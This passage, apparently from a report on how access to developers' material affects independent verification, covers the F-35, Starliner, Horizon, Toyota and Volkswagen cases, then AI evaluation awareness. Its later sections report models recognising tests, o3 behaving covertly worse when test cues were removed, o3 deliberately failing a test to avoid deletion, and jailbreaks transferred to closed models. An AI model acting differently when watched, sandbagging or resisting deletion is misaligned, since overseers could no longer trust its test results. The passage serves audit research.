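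That figure overstates how often contractors claim rights they don't have, because one bad marking in a sample is enough to get a whole delivery rejected. If a share *p* of documents has bad markings and reviewers sample *n* documents, the chance of finding at least one bad marking is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a sample of 20, errors in 8 per cent of documents would get about 80 per cent of deliveries rejected. Even so, a wrong marking can keep a document from a verifier who is entitled to see it, and corrections sometimes take months or years.

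Some programmes don't know which data rights the government already holds, and GAO warns that a programme with poor records may buy the same rights twice. The F-15 programme learned, through a tool the Air Force built to search its old contracts, that the government had always held full rights to the data for a troublesome part. By February 2025, individual programmes could no longer use the tool, after trouble funding it.

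All of this evidence concerns repair, and it probably overstates the difficulty for verifiers. A manufacturer could lose a large income to rival repair shops but has much less to lose from a confidential review. One of the main legal arguments also doesn't carry over to verification. By statute the Pentagon gets unlimited rights to technical data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except for detailed manufacturing or process data, and it disagrees with manufacturers about information that fits both descriptions. A verifier checking whether software cuts the power to a heater has little use for manufacturing data. But stale copies, wrong markings and lost records would hamper a verifier just as much as a mechanic.

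GAO asked Congress to clear up the disagreement over manufacturing data and made three recommendations to the Pentagon, which accepted them all. As of September 2026, GAO still listed all four as open and had found no action by Congress. The Pentagon planned to publish better guidance in July 2027 for programmes already in service. It expected to finish assessing the review tools by September 2027, although its intellectual property team had said it lacked the resources for a technical analysis of them. A system for sharing lessons between programmes was also waiting for new guidance.

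### Boeing's Starliner

NASA had some of the data rights it needed for Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, but didn't use them. Boeing received a fixed-price contract in 2014 under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, in which companies own their spacecraft and NASA pays for rides to the Space Station. This arrangement gives NASA less claim on a company's internal records than buying the vehicle would, but the contract did include limited rights to data from Boeing's flight simulator training.

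*NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a summary of audit findings by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reports that NASA had not exercised its rights to the simulator data, so it did not fully analyse the failures that occurred in the simulations. The OIG has since specified that this was before Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in June 2024. Its *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists the audit as *NASA's Management of Its Commercial Crew Program* (IG-26-011, 30 June 2026).

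That flight went so badly that the two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA later classed it as a Type A mishap, the most serious kind. Howell (2026) wrote in the Space.com article *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that the simulator data would probably have helped with crew safety before the launch.

It might have, but it is hard to say how much it would have helped on this flight. The long-standing problems that have kept NASA from certifying Starliner are helium leaks, propulsion system failures and parachute anomalies. A simulator can reveal a leak only if somebody has modelled it. It would be better at exposing faults in flight software or crew procedures. The audit is strong evidence that NASA passed up information about known failures, but weaker evidence that the information would have prevented the mishap.

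The inspector general attributed the wider problems to overconfidence. Boeing had long experience of spaceflight and was using components that had already flown, and NASA accepted launch and test schedules that turned out to be unrealistic. This kind of trust makes it easy to neglect a right of access, because examining the data takes time and the people in charge expect to find no problems.

The audit made six recommendations, including that NASA should have access to companies' simulator testing of hardware and software changes, and NASA agreed to all of them. NASA will also need people to study the results, and the inspector general warned that staff shortages could further weaken the agency's oversight.

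## When material arrives late, is withheld or is wrong

NASA never looked at some of Boeing's simulator data, although it had the right to. More often, the problem is that the material a verifier asks for arrives late, incomplete or wrong. Each of these damages the verifier's conclusion in a different way.

Suppose the routine that changes the parking meters' clocks to summer time runs a week early, so that for seven days the meters start charging at seven in the morning instead of eight.

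- **Late:** The developer sends the code after the town has installed 400 meters. The verifier finds the error, but the town now has to pay for 400 updates or put up with a week of wrong charges every spring.
- **Withheld:** The developer sends the code on time but keeps back a log of complaints from another town, where the same thing happened last year. The verifier runs out of time before reaching the clock routine and has no idea that it should have started there.
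- **Wrong:** An engineer explains that the meters take the time from a radio signal. The verifier sensibly skips the routine and reports that the clocks are fine.

Late material is the easiest of these problems to notice because verifiers know what they are waiting for, but once they have accepted a wrong explanation, they have no reason to keep looking.

### Late deliveries at NASA

NASA warns its verifiers that a defect in a document is more expensive to fix if they report it after the document has been "baselined", or frozen as the agreed version.

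Late deliveries also leave less time to find the defect. *Software Assurance Challenges for the Commercial Crew Program* (Cuyno, Malnick and Schaeffer, 2015) describes a small team that assessed software documents from the companies competing to fly NASA's astronauts. The companies often delivered documents at the last minute, so the team set minimum criteria for each assessment, plus "stretch goals" that it pursued only if it had time left. When a delivery was late, the team presumably dropped the stretch goals first. The companies were also working under several agreements at once, and a company could deliver an old version of a document under one agreement when a newer version existed under another.

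The programme let only named people see each company's data, to keep its secrets from rivals. At first the team couldn't get access for all its members and had to nominate one person per company.

Cuyno and colleagues, who were describing their own team, name no defect that it missed as a result and write that it still produced high-quality work. They also report that 99 per cent of the team's comments were accepted, which suggests that the problems it raised were real but doesn't show whether it missed others for lack of time.

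In NASA's best-documented wait for access, the team that waited was developing software, not verifying it. The team, at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, was writing the programs that controllers would use to prepare and launch the Orion capsule and its rocket. To test the programs with Orion's systems, it needed an emulator, which imitates the launch site's ground equipment, at Lockheed Martin's laboratory in Colorado. NASA had delivered it in June 2017. The team could log in from Florida to update and fix the emulator at the rocket's equivalent laboratory in Alabama, but not the one in Colorado, so someone had to travel there and book time in a busy laboratory.

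Arranging a remote connection to the emulator took two years, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Development of Ground and Flight Application Software for the Artemis Program* (2020). The delay came from Lockheed's security concerns, NASA's own security rules, the need to agree on a network design and the need for more firewalls, rather than from anyone refusing access. The team could read data from the emulator in September 2019 and send it commands that November.

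The documented harm is modest. The team had to travel more, had less flexibility in testing and faced a greater risk of delay. By October 2019 its software had cost about $51 million, some $14 million more than planned, but the inspector general did not work out how much of the overrun came from the missing connection. Late hardware and changing requirements also contributed. In August 2019 alone, the team needed another 190 hours to deal with revised requirements after updates to Orion's flight software.

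NASA's independent verifiers examined the same software, and the audit mentions no trouble with their access. A verifier could easily get stuck in the same kind of negotiation, and one with a short contract might never get access, but the Orion case documents neither problem.

### The F-35 simulation

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports on how weapons perform in realistic combat. No test range could reproduce the dense air defences of a major military power, so DOT&E required 64 trials of the F-35 fighter in the Joint Simulation Environment, a facility in Maryland where pilots fly simulated F-35s against simulated threats. In its report for the 2020 fiscal year, DOT&E described the facility as the only place to evaluate the aircraft adequately, short of combat with such a power.

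The simulator needs a model of the aircraft, which the F-35's builder, Lockheed Martin, supplies as "F-35 In-a-Box". Lockheed was originally going to run the whole simulation, but in 2015 the Pentagon gave the job to a government team and expected it to finish in 2017. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2021 records that the schedule then slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed.

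The testers completed the trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The approval came after nearly thirteen years and fifteen lots of production, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2024. A bad result in the simulator could still have led to changes in the aircraft's software or in later orders, but it would have come too late to affect the decision to build those fifteen lots.

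There is some evidence that Lockheed was to blame for delivering its model late. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 programme, said in November 2019 that a dispute over the intellectual property in nine algorithms had delayed the model's initial integration into the simulator, as Host (2019) reported for Jane's. Trimble and Bruno, in *Ongoing Legal Dispute Caused 2.5-Year F-35 System Delay*, also traced the delay to the dispute. Lockheed maintained that it had developed the algorithms entirely at its own expense, which would have limited the government's licence to use them.

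But Lockheed had said in September that it had delivered everything required for the software, according to *F-35 Testing Delays Continue, Even as Aircraft Has Made Its Combat Debut* (2019). The programme later said the simulator tests did not need the nine algorithms, Defense Daily reported.

The official test reports put most of the blame elsewhere. DOT&E found that the government team had made good progress in integrating Lockheed's model during the second half of 2019, when Fick was complaining about the dispute. Two years later, it wrote that the team had underestimated the effort needed to integrate the simulation and to prove it accurate by comparing its behaviour with data from real flights. Three outside research institutions had reviewed the project that May and concluded that it needed more money and people.

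The testers' explanation covers more of the delay. The dispute may well have caused delays up to 2019, but when Fick spoke, the team already had the model and the trials were still almost four years away. None of these accounts shows how much of the delay each cause produced.

The testing was certainly late. The public can't tell whether the delay did further damage, such as making a flaw more expensive to fix than it would have been in 2017, because the results are in a classified report.

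The Pentagon and Lockheed settled the lawsuit in March 2024 after nearly five years. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) told Congress that the agreement made future deliveries of the model possible. The simulator has still lagged behind the aircraft. One version of the F-35's software first flew in December 2021, but work to integrate the matching model began only in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal 2025, reports that the date for approving that model for testing had moved from fiscal 2026 to early fiscal 2027. After a release due the following year, the programme had only one more model under contract. The testers called this "unacceptable" because they want a model for every release that adds new capabilities.

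### The Post Office's Horizon system

A withheld document can do more damage than a late one. One of the worst British examples is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and prosecuted hundreds of them.

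In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired a small firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, to look into the complaints. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. It also disclosed that the Post Office had told it of two defects that affected 76 branches.

In its last report, in April 2015, Second Sight complained that it had not received three things it had asked for. The first was the Post Office's complete legal files on its prosecutions, which could show whether anyone had looked for a software fault before charging a sub-postmaster. The second was emails from Post Office staff who had worked at Fujitsu's site in Bracknell in 2008, which might settle whether people there could alter a branch's records remotely. The third was details of the suspense accounts, where the Post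 Office held money that it couldn't match to a transaction. If some of the "missing" money had ended up in those accounts, sub-postmasters had been paying for a bookkeeping error.

The Post Office replied that its internal legal papers were confidential and that Second Sight had enough to do its job. By then, the Post Office had given Second Sight notice.

Second Sight at least knew that these items existed and could tell readers that it hadn't seen them. Fujitsu also kept a Known Error Log, in which its support staff recorded faults and workarounds. More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, and their lawyers asked for the log. The Post Office resisted at first and disputed the log's relevance. After the log and Fujitsu's records of individual incidents were disclosed, the sub-postmasters' expert could match faults to discrepancies in branch accounts.

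One of the faults, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop entries made at one counter from appearing at another, so staff might enter the same transfer twice and create a false shortfall in the accounts. Fujitsu's staff had known about the underlying problem for years before they released a fix in 2006. Someone watching the screen at that branch would have seen only that the books didn't balance, which could also have been a sign of theft.

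In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had repeatedly caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Second Sight's 2013 statement accurately described what the firm had seen, but it was easy to read as a finding about Horizon, and the Post Office used it to defend the system.

The Post Office's own prosecutions led to around 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew to the people it was prosecuting. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

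Most of those convictions came before Second Sight started work, so the refusals to the firm did not cause them. The material that mattered in those cases was what the Post Office withheld from defendants and their lawyers. The refusals plausibly delayed the judgment, which came more than four and a half years after Second Sight's last report. Even that is uncertain, because the Post Office already knew about some of the faults and might have disputed a better-informed report just as stubbornly.

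The Post Office also gave wrong answers. It said publicly that nobody could alter a branch's records remotely, but had to admit during the litigation that Fujitsu could. Second Sight had doubted the denial and asked for the Bracknell emails to test it, so the missing documents made the false denial harder to disprove.

### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle software

NASA had far better access when it studied Toyota's cars, but one wrong statement may still have misled it. In 2010, after many reports of Toyotas speeding up by themselves, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could be the cause. In these cars, a computer reads the position of the accelerator pedal and decides how far to open the throttle. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's source code and tested parts and whole cars.

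Electrical interference or a software error can change one of the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. Some memory has hardware that detects and repairs single changes. If a car's memory has this protection, a verifier can give much less attention to what would happen if one digit flipped.

NASA reported in early 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that would explain the high-speed cases, but added that this did not rule out an electronic cause. Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, dropped that caution and announced that there was no electronic cause.

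In October 2013 Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified in an Oklahoma lawsuit over a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. He said Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory had error correction, but that in the 2005 Camry it did not. According to Barr, a single flipped digit in the table that kept track of running tasks could stop a task that controlled the throttle, and the throttle could then stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator. When experts for the plaintiffs deliberately stopped that task in a Camry, the car lost control of its throttle.

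Toyota denied that its software was to blame and pointed to NASA's findings. It also reasonably objected that the experts had created the fault in the demonstration themselves. Nobody had observed it in ordinary driving. Barr could not show that a digit had flipped in the car that crashed, and explained that a fault like this would leave no trace. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the two sides settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

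The verdict and the settlement do not prove that flipped digits made Toyotas accelerate. Neither does the $1.2 billion that Toyota agreed to pay in 2014 to end a criminal investigation, which concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals. If Barr was right about the memory, NASA discounted one kind of fault because it believed the car had a protection that it lacked. With the right information, NASA would plausibly have examined that kind of fault more closely. It is still unknown whether NASA would have reached a different conclusion, or whether the fault ever hurt anyone.

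Reading the source code was not enough to catch this mistake, because the protection would have been in the hardware. NASA would have needed the chip's documentation or a test of the memory. An auditor who can examine every line of a program, or every weight in an AI model, may still depend on the developer's account of everything around it.

### When the developer hires the verifier

When a developer hires its own verifier, NASA can set up a surveillance team. The team reads the verifier's plan and reports, sits in on meetings and looks for signs that the work is going badly, but it normally doesn't analyse the software. The developer controls access to nearly all of these documents and meetings. It may hand over the documents but ask the team not to speak to the verifier directly, which NASA considers undesirable but workable.

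NASA warns that a surveillance team can be "starved" of information. If a contract requires the verifier to share its findings with "stakeholders" but doesn't list them, the developer can leave the surveillance team off the distribution list without breaking any rule. Unless the contract spells out who gets what, NASA is "at the mercy of" whoever happens to be the verifier or the developer's liaison.

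The liaison is typically one employee who looks after the verifier on top of a regular job. If that person is busy and doesn't pass findings on, senior managers may not learn about a backlog of unresolved problems until a major review. NASA gives the example of a verifier that raised issues steadily through 2018 but had only a third of them resolved by December, with a critical design review due in February. A team that can see those figures would ask whether anyone is working on the other issues. There may be a good explanation, but a team that hasn't been given the figures wouldn't know to ask for it.

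Developers and verifiers also sometimes exclude the team from meetings where they are settling a dispute, saying that people will speak more freely. That is probably true, but NASA still advises the team to treat the exclusion as a possible sign of trouble, because how the two sides handle a disagreement is among the most useful things the team could observe.

Scarce information can also make a team too alarmed, which NASA calls "The Sky is Falling" fallacy. A team that has seen very little can think of many alarming questions but has no evidence to dismiss any of them, so it lists them all as risks. If there were 20 possible problems, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real, a team with full access would check all 20 and report one real problem on average. A team with little information might report all 20, and on average 19 of them would be false.

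Aerospace had described a milder form of this at the FBI, where reviewers working from documents counted every ambiguity against the software. False alarms waste the developer's time and give it a reason to ignore the next warning, which could be real. NASA advises asking whether things are really as bad as each risk suggests, and looking for another analysis or question that could settle the matter. This helps, but a team can follow the advice only if someone will answer its questions.

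NASA based these warnings on the experience of earlier surveillance teams, but it does not name any project or accident. The warnings are good evidence that overseers run short of information, but weak evidence of the harm this has caused.

### Routine gaps in Hawaii

Most access problems never reach a courtroom. Hawaii's chief information officer must by law send the state's IV&V reports to the legislature within ten days of receiving them, so anyone can read what material the verifiers lacked. Public Consulting Group's *IV&V Monthly Status Report* (2026) covers February's work on a new unemployment insurance system and describes mild cases of late, withheld and wrong material.

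The verifiers had no access to the environment where the vendor tests its software. The project reported that it had released 58 per cent of the system's requirements for testing, and Public Consulting Group printed that figure but noted that it couldn't verify it independently. Neither the verifiers nor the state's labour department, which is the customer, could see the dashboard of automated test results.

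When the firm did have both records it needed for a comparison, it found problems quickly. It checked a spreadsheet of the system's connections to other systems against the project's official tracking tool. The tool had no entry for 17 per cent of the connections on the spreadsheet, and 72 per cent had no defined status.

The project had also accepted a revised schedule that overwrote earlier versions and changed the tasks' identifying labels, which made it hard to see what had slipped. The verifiers objected with good reason, but they conceded that repairing the schedule would delay the project further, so they confined their recommendations to any future revision.

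The wrong information came from a forecast, and nobody had falsified anything. The project's own dashboard predicted when programming would finish by dividing the remaining work by the team's recent speed. Both numbers were correct, but the calculation left out the new work that kept arriving. If *R* is the number of tasks left, *v* the number finished each month and *g* the number added each month, the dashboard calculated *R*/*v* when it should have used something closer to *R*/(*v* − *g*).

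At the end of February the team had finished 916 of 1,356 tasks, so 440 remained, and the project was adding about 50 a month. If the team were finishing 100 a month (an invented figure), the dashboard would show 4.4 months of work left, but allowing for the new tasks gives 8.8. When the verifiers first raised the problem, the dashboard showed the project finishing four months early. They warned that this "creates a false sense of progress", and could say so with confidence because they had the underlying counts.

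Their own forecast was not entirely clear either. In one place they forecast that programming would finish 0.3 to 0.5 months behind schedule, and in another, between 0.4 months ahead and 0.2 months behind. The second forecast took into account that the project had moved its deadline from 9 to 31 October.

The same firm had a smaller gap in its material on another Hawaiian project, a new business registration system. In a report that reached the legislature in December 2025, Public Consulting Group (2025) said it couldn't validate the total budget because its figures covered only the contracts it had received.

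The documented harm in Hawaii is limited to weaker conclusions. The verifiers rated testing on the unemployment system as high risk, but they had other reasons, including the lack of an approved test plan. Access to the test environment could plausibly have revealed faults in the software or shown that the 58 per cent was accurate. Legislators could at least see which figures nobody had checked, although the chief information officer's letter enclosing February's report is dated 17 April, about seven weeks after the month ended.

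## What can be learned by querying a system from outside

A verifier who receives nothing from the developer can still test a parking meter by putting in coins and seeing what happens. The verifier who believed the engineer's story about a radio signal could have found the error by checking a meter at 7:30 a.m. in the week before the clocks changed and seeing it charge when parking should have been free.

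Testing a system from outside measures what it does, which is what its users care about, and requires no theory of how it works. This matters a great deal for AI models, because nobody can tell what a model will say to a customer about paracetamol by reading its billions of weights, but anyone can ask it. The test can also be repeated, so people who doubt a verifier's report can have someone else check it.

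### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an auditor asks the medicine model 300 questions, picked at random from the kind that customers send, and gets no dangerous answers. The model might still give one occasionally. If it does so with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible, the auditor can set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

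(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

By the statistical rule of three, an auditor who runs 300 tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If a million customers each ask the model one question, a rate just under that bound could still give nearly 10,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million tests without a failure. A computer could ask that many questions, but a person or another program would also have to mark the answers.

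Civil aviation has a much stricter standard, under which some safety-critical equipment is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one machine. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated a related figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is a tenth of the hourly rate above. Testers would wait over 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

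Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Slow systems can be tested in less time. A flight controller takes in about ten inputs a second, so even a short flight contains a huge number of chances to fail. If a system receives one input a day and testers can feed it one every tenth of a second, the million years of testing would fall to about sixteen months. Butler and Finelli thought even that was optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and testers have to check whether each answer is right.

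Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they found that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts now concerned matters such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. They also complained that people credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, when they had only shown how much testing each claim would require.

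So the limit depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He worried that they would miss chances to reduce risk if they only followed standards that don't require such measurements. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly for its most demanding category of systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

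Access to the source code would not necessarily let a verifier certify a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that the statistics also fail when analysts model a program's internal structure. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody collects evidence on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. The case for white-box access therefore has to be that it helps verifiers find particular faults.

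### Faults that need a rare combination

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble the way people will use the system. For example, a parking meter might have 40 yes/no inputs, such as whether it is a public holiday, whether the battery is low and whether the card reader is on. A programmer could add a secret rule that makes parking free for one exact combination. Trying all 2⁴⁰ combinations (about 1.1 trillion) at 1,000 tests a second would take about 35 years, but a verifier reading the code might notice the rule in an afternoon. A low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't rule out abuse, because the programmer knows the combination and can use it repeatedly.

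Most faults are easier to trigger. If a fault depends on only three of the 40 inputs, one random test in eight will trigger it, and the chance that 50 random tests all miss it is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Outside testing therefore finds simple mistakes well but is very bad at finding faults that someone has deliberately hidden.

A language model has far more possible inputs than the meter. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ sequences. But reading a model's weights is also less like reading source code, because the weights contain no line such as "if these ten words appear, recommend 40 grams". An auditor who has the weights still has to search for such behavior, though with better tools, such as gradients. Only experiments can show how much those tools help.

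### Systems that recognise a test

Testers have a different problem if the system can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose the medicine model gives a dangerous answer with probability *q* in real use, but recognises a test with probability *r* and then always behaves well. The failure rate in tests will be *q*(1 − *r*). If *q* is 1 per cent, 300 tests turn out like this:

| Share of tests recognised (*r*) | Failure rate seen in tests | Chance that all 300 tests pass | Clean tests needed to show that *q* is below 1% |
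|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 300 |
| 0.45 | 0.55% | 19% | about 550 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

The last column is useful only to an auditor who knows *r*. The table also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. A question about lethal doses probably looks more like a test than a question about opening hours does, so the model may recognise the most important tests most easily.

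Volkswagen sold diesel cars with an *r* close to 1. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. When the engine's software detected signs of that schedule, it ran the pollution controls properly. It cut them back on the road, so the cars could have passed the laboratory test however many times regulators repeated it.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had a West Virginia University team drive three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. The team had no access to the cars' software, but it found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

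The road tests showed that the cars polluted but not why. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations and carried out a recall that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the next model year. Computer scientists at Ruhr University Bochum and the University of California, San Diego later analysed the software from the engine's control unit, using technical documents that circulated among car-tuning enthusiasts. They found code that compared the distance the car had travelled over time with curves matching the official test schedules.

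Better outside testing caught Volkswagen, probably faster than a code review would have. The documents described the relevant function as related to engine noise, so a reviewer with no reason for suspicion could easily have missed it. Once people knew something was wrong, they could explain it by reading the code, which they could not have done from road tests alone.

### Evaluation awareness in AI models

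AI researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

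That was an exam with the question written at the top. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models wonder about tests unprompted, or whether they act differently if they do. (They did make their method work through queries alone, so anyone can repeat it on a new model.)

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Anthropic included the results in the system card, the report it published with the model in February 2026. Given two conversations, the model picked out the test 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When shown only a test, it recognised it as one 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent. Yet during the institute's other tests, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An auditor who counted those mentions would have wrongly concluded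 that the new model was worse at recognising tests.

The institute found no case of the model sabotaging safety research, but it warned that the model's awareness of being tested complicated the result. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that early versions of the model often mentioned testing during its trials. It decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

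Other researchers have also found that a model's silence about being tested is a poor guide to whether it has recognised the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found a pattern in each model's activations that separated test questions from real ones, though it worked better in some layers than in others. When the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 94 per cent of each model's responses gave no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which responses did.

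Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. They then removed from the models' reasoning every mention of testing they could detect. The difference in style remained, at 7 per cent in one model and 65 per cent in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

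### Does recognising a test change what models do?

Recognition alone does no harm to a test. A driver who knows that an examiner is in the car may drive exactly as usual.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3, in which researchers edited the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages in another set of runs lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. If the first pair of figures carried over to real use, the effect would correspond to an *r* of about 0.45 in the table, and a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in five. Apollo Research sells evaluations and was arguing for more access, but the experiment tested the effect directly and the two edits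 gave consistent results.

Anthropic tried something similar on Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's activations for pairs of prompts, one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set from the other to get patterns associated with tests. They then weakened these patterns while the model worked. Weakening one of the four patterns moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from an operator. Weakening the others had much less effect. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion of a test might be part of how it spots people trying to misuse it, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attempts at misuse.

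Some evidence points the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in one, although it examined the change in behaviour in depth in only one model.

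An audit can also make a model look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem's *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Tests of ability can be distorted too. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model, again o3, worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

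These results show that awareness sometimes changes behaviour enough to spoil a test, but they don't support a single value of *r* for AI models. A query-only auditor would also struggle to find the value for a particular model, since Apollo Research had to edit the model's reasoning and Anthropic had to alter its activations.

An AI auditor could instead run the equivalent of a road test, using questions that real users asked. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the model's last reply and having the model under examination write a new one. The developer holds most of those conversations, however, so an outside auditor needs either its cooperation or a public collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that public collections are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. They also found that conversations kept traces of the original model even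 after the researchers replaced up to nine messages.

Some situations are too dangerous to test in the real world. Driving a polluting car around California for a few weeks does little harm, but auditors shouldn't give a model control of a real power station to find out whether it would commit sabotage. They have to stage the situations that worry them most, and the model might recognise that they are staged.

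### The case against query-only audits, and Google's claim

In 2024, before most of this evidence existed, Casper and colleagues argued that query-only audits miss failures that the auditors' usual questions don't trigger, because there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. In their view, a developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Volkswagen did much the same with emissions tests, which followed a published schedule of speeds.

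They also objected that queries don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, such as a model and its filters. This is a fair objection to the access auditors usually had, but a developer can switch off the filters without showing anyone the weights.

Unreliable explanations are harder to fix. If the medicine model recommends a wrong dose and the auditor asks why, the reply is more output from the same model. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that such justifications tend not to reflect how the model reached its answer. Without knowing the cause, the auditor can only give the developer a list of bad answers to train against, and this may leave the problem in place. Researchers have undone models' safety training almost completely by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

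Casper and colleagues' most ambitious argument is about proving that a model lacks a fault. A query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of answers that seem unbiased. But if the auditor could show that the model's activations don't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model would have no basis for treating them differently.

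The logic is sound, but the example gives it limited support. A capable model that reads "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, if only to follow the conversation. An auditor who found this representation still wouldn't know whether the model panders, and one who found nothing might have missed something that a better search would find. Looking inside can supply stronger evidence than queries, but auditors are still far from being able to prove that something is absent from a large model, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are unfinished.

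They also concede that some query-only attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to open models, then sent those attacks to the closed models as ordinary queries. An auditor with no special access can use the same method.

In 2021, Google claimed that there would always be something better than access to source code. This is more defensible than Casper and colleagues allow, because the sentence they quote doesn't mention the weights. Google could have cited the Volkswagen case, where input/output auditing revealed the cheating years before anyone published an analysis of the code. But "always" is too strong. If a fault appears only with one combination of inputs in a trillion, or a model recognises every test, auditors could check inputs and outputs indefinitely and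 see nothing wrong.

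## Experiments on how much internal access improves AI audits

None of the studies of government software isolated the effect of access, but AI researchers have come closer. They can train a model to have a particular fault, give auditors different amounts of access to the model, and see which auditors find the fault.

### Anthropic's auditing game

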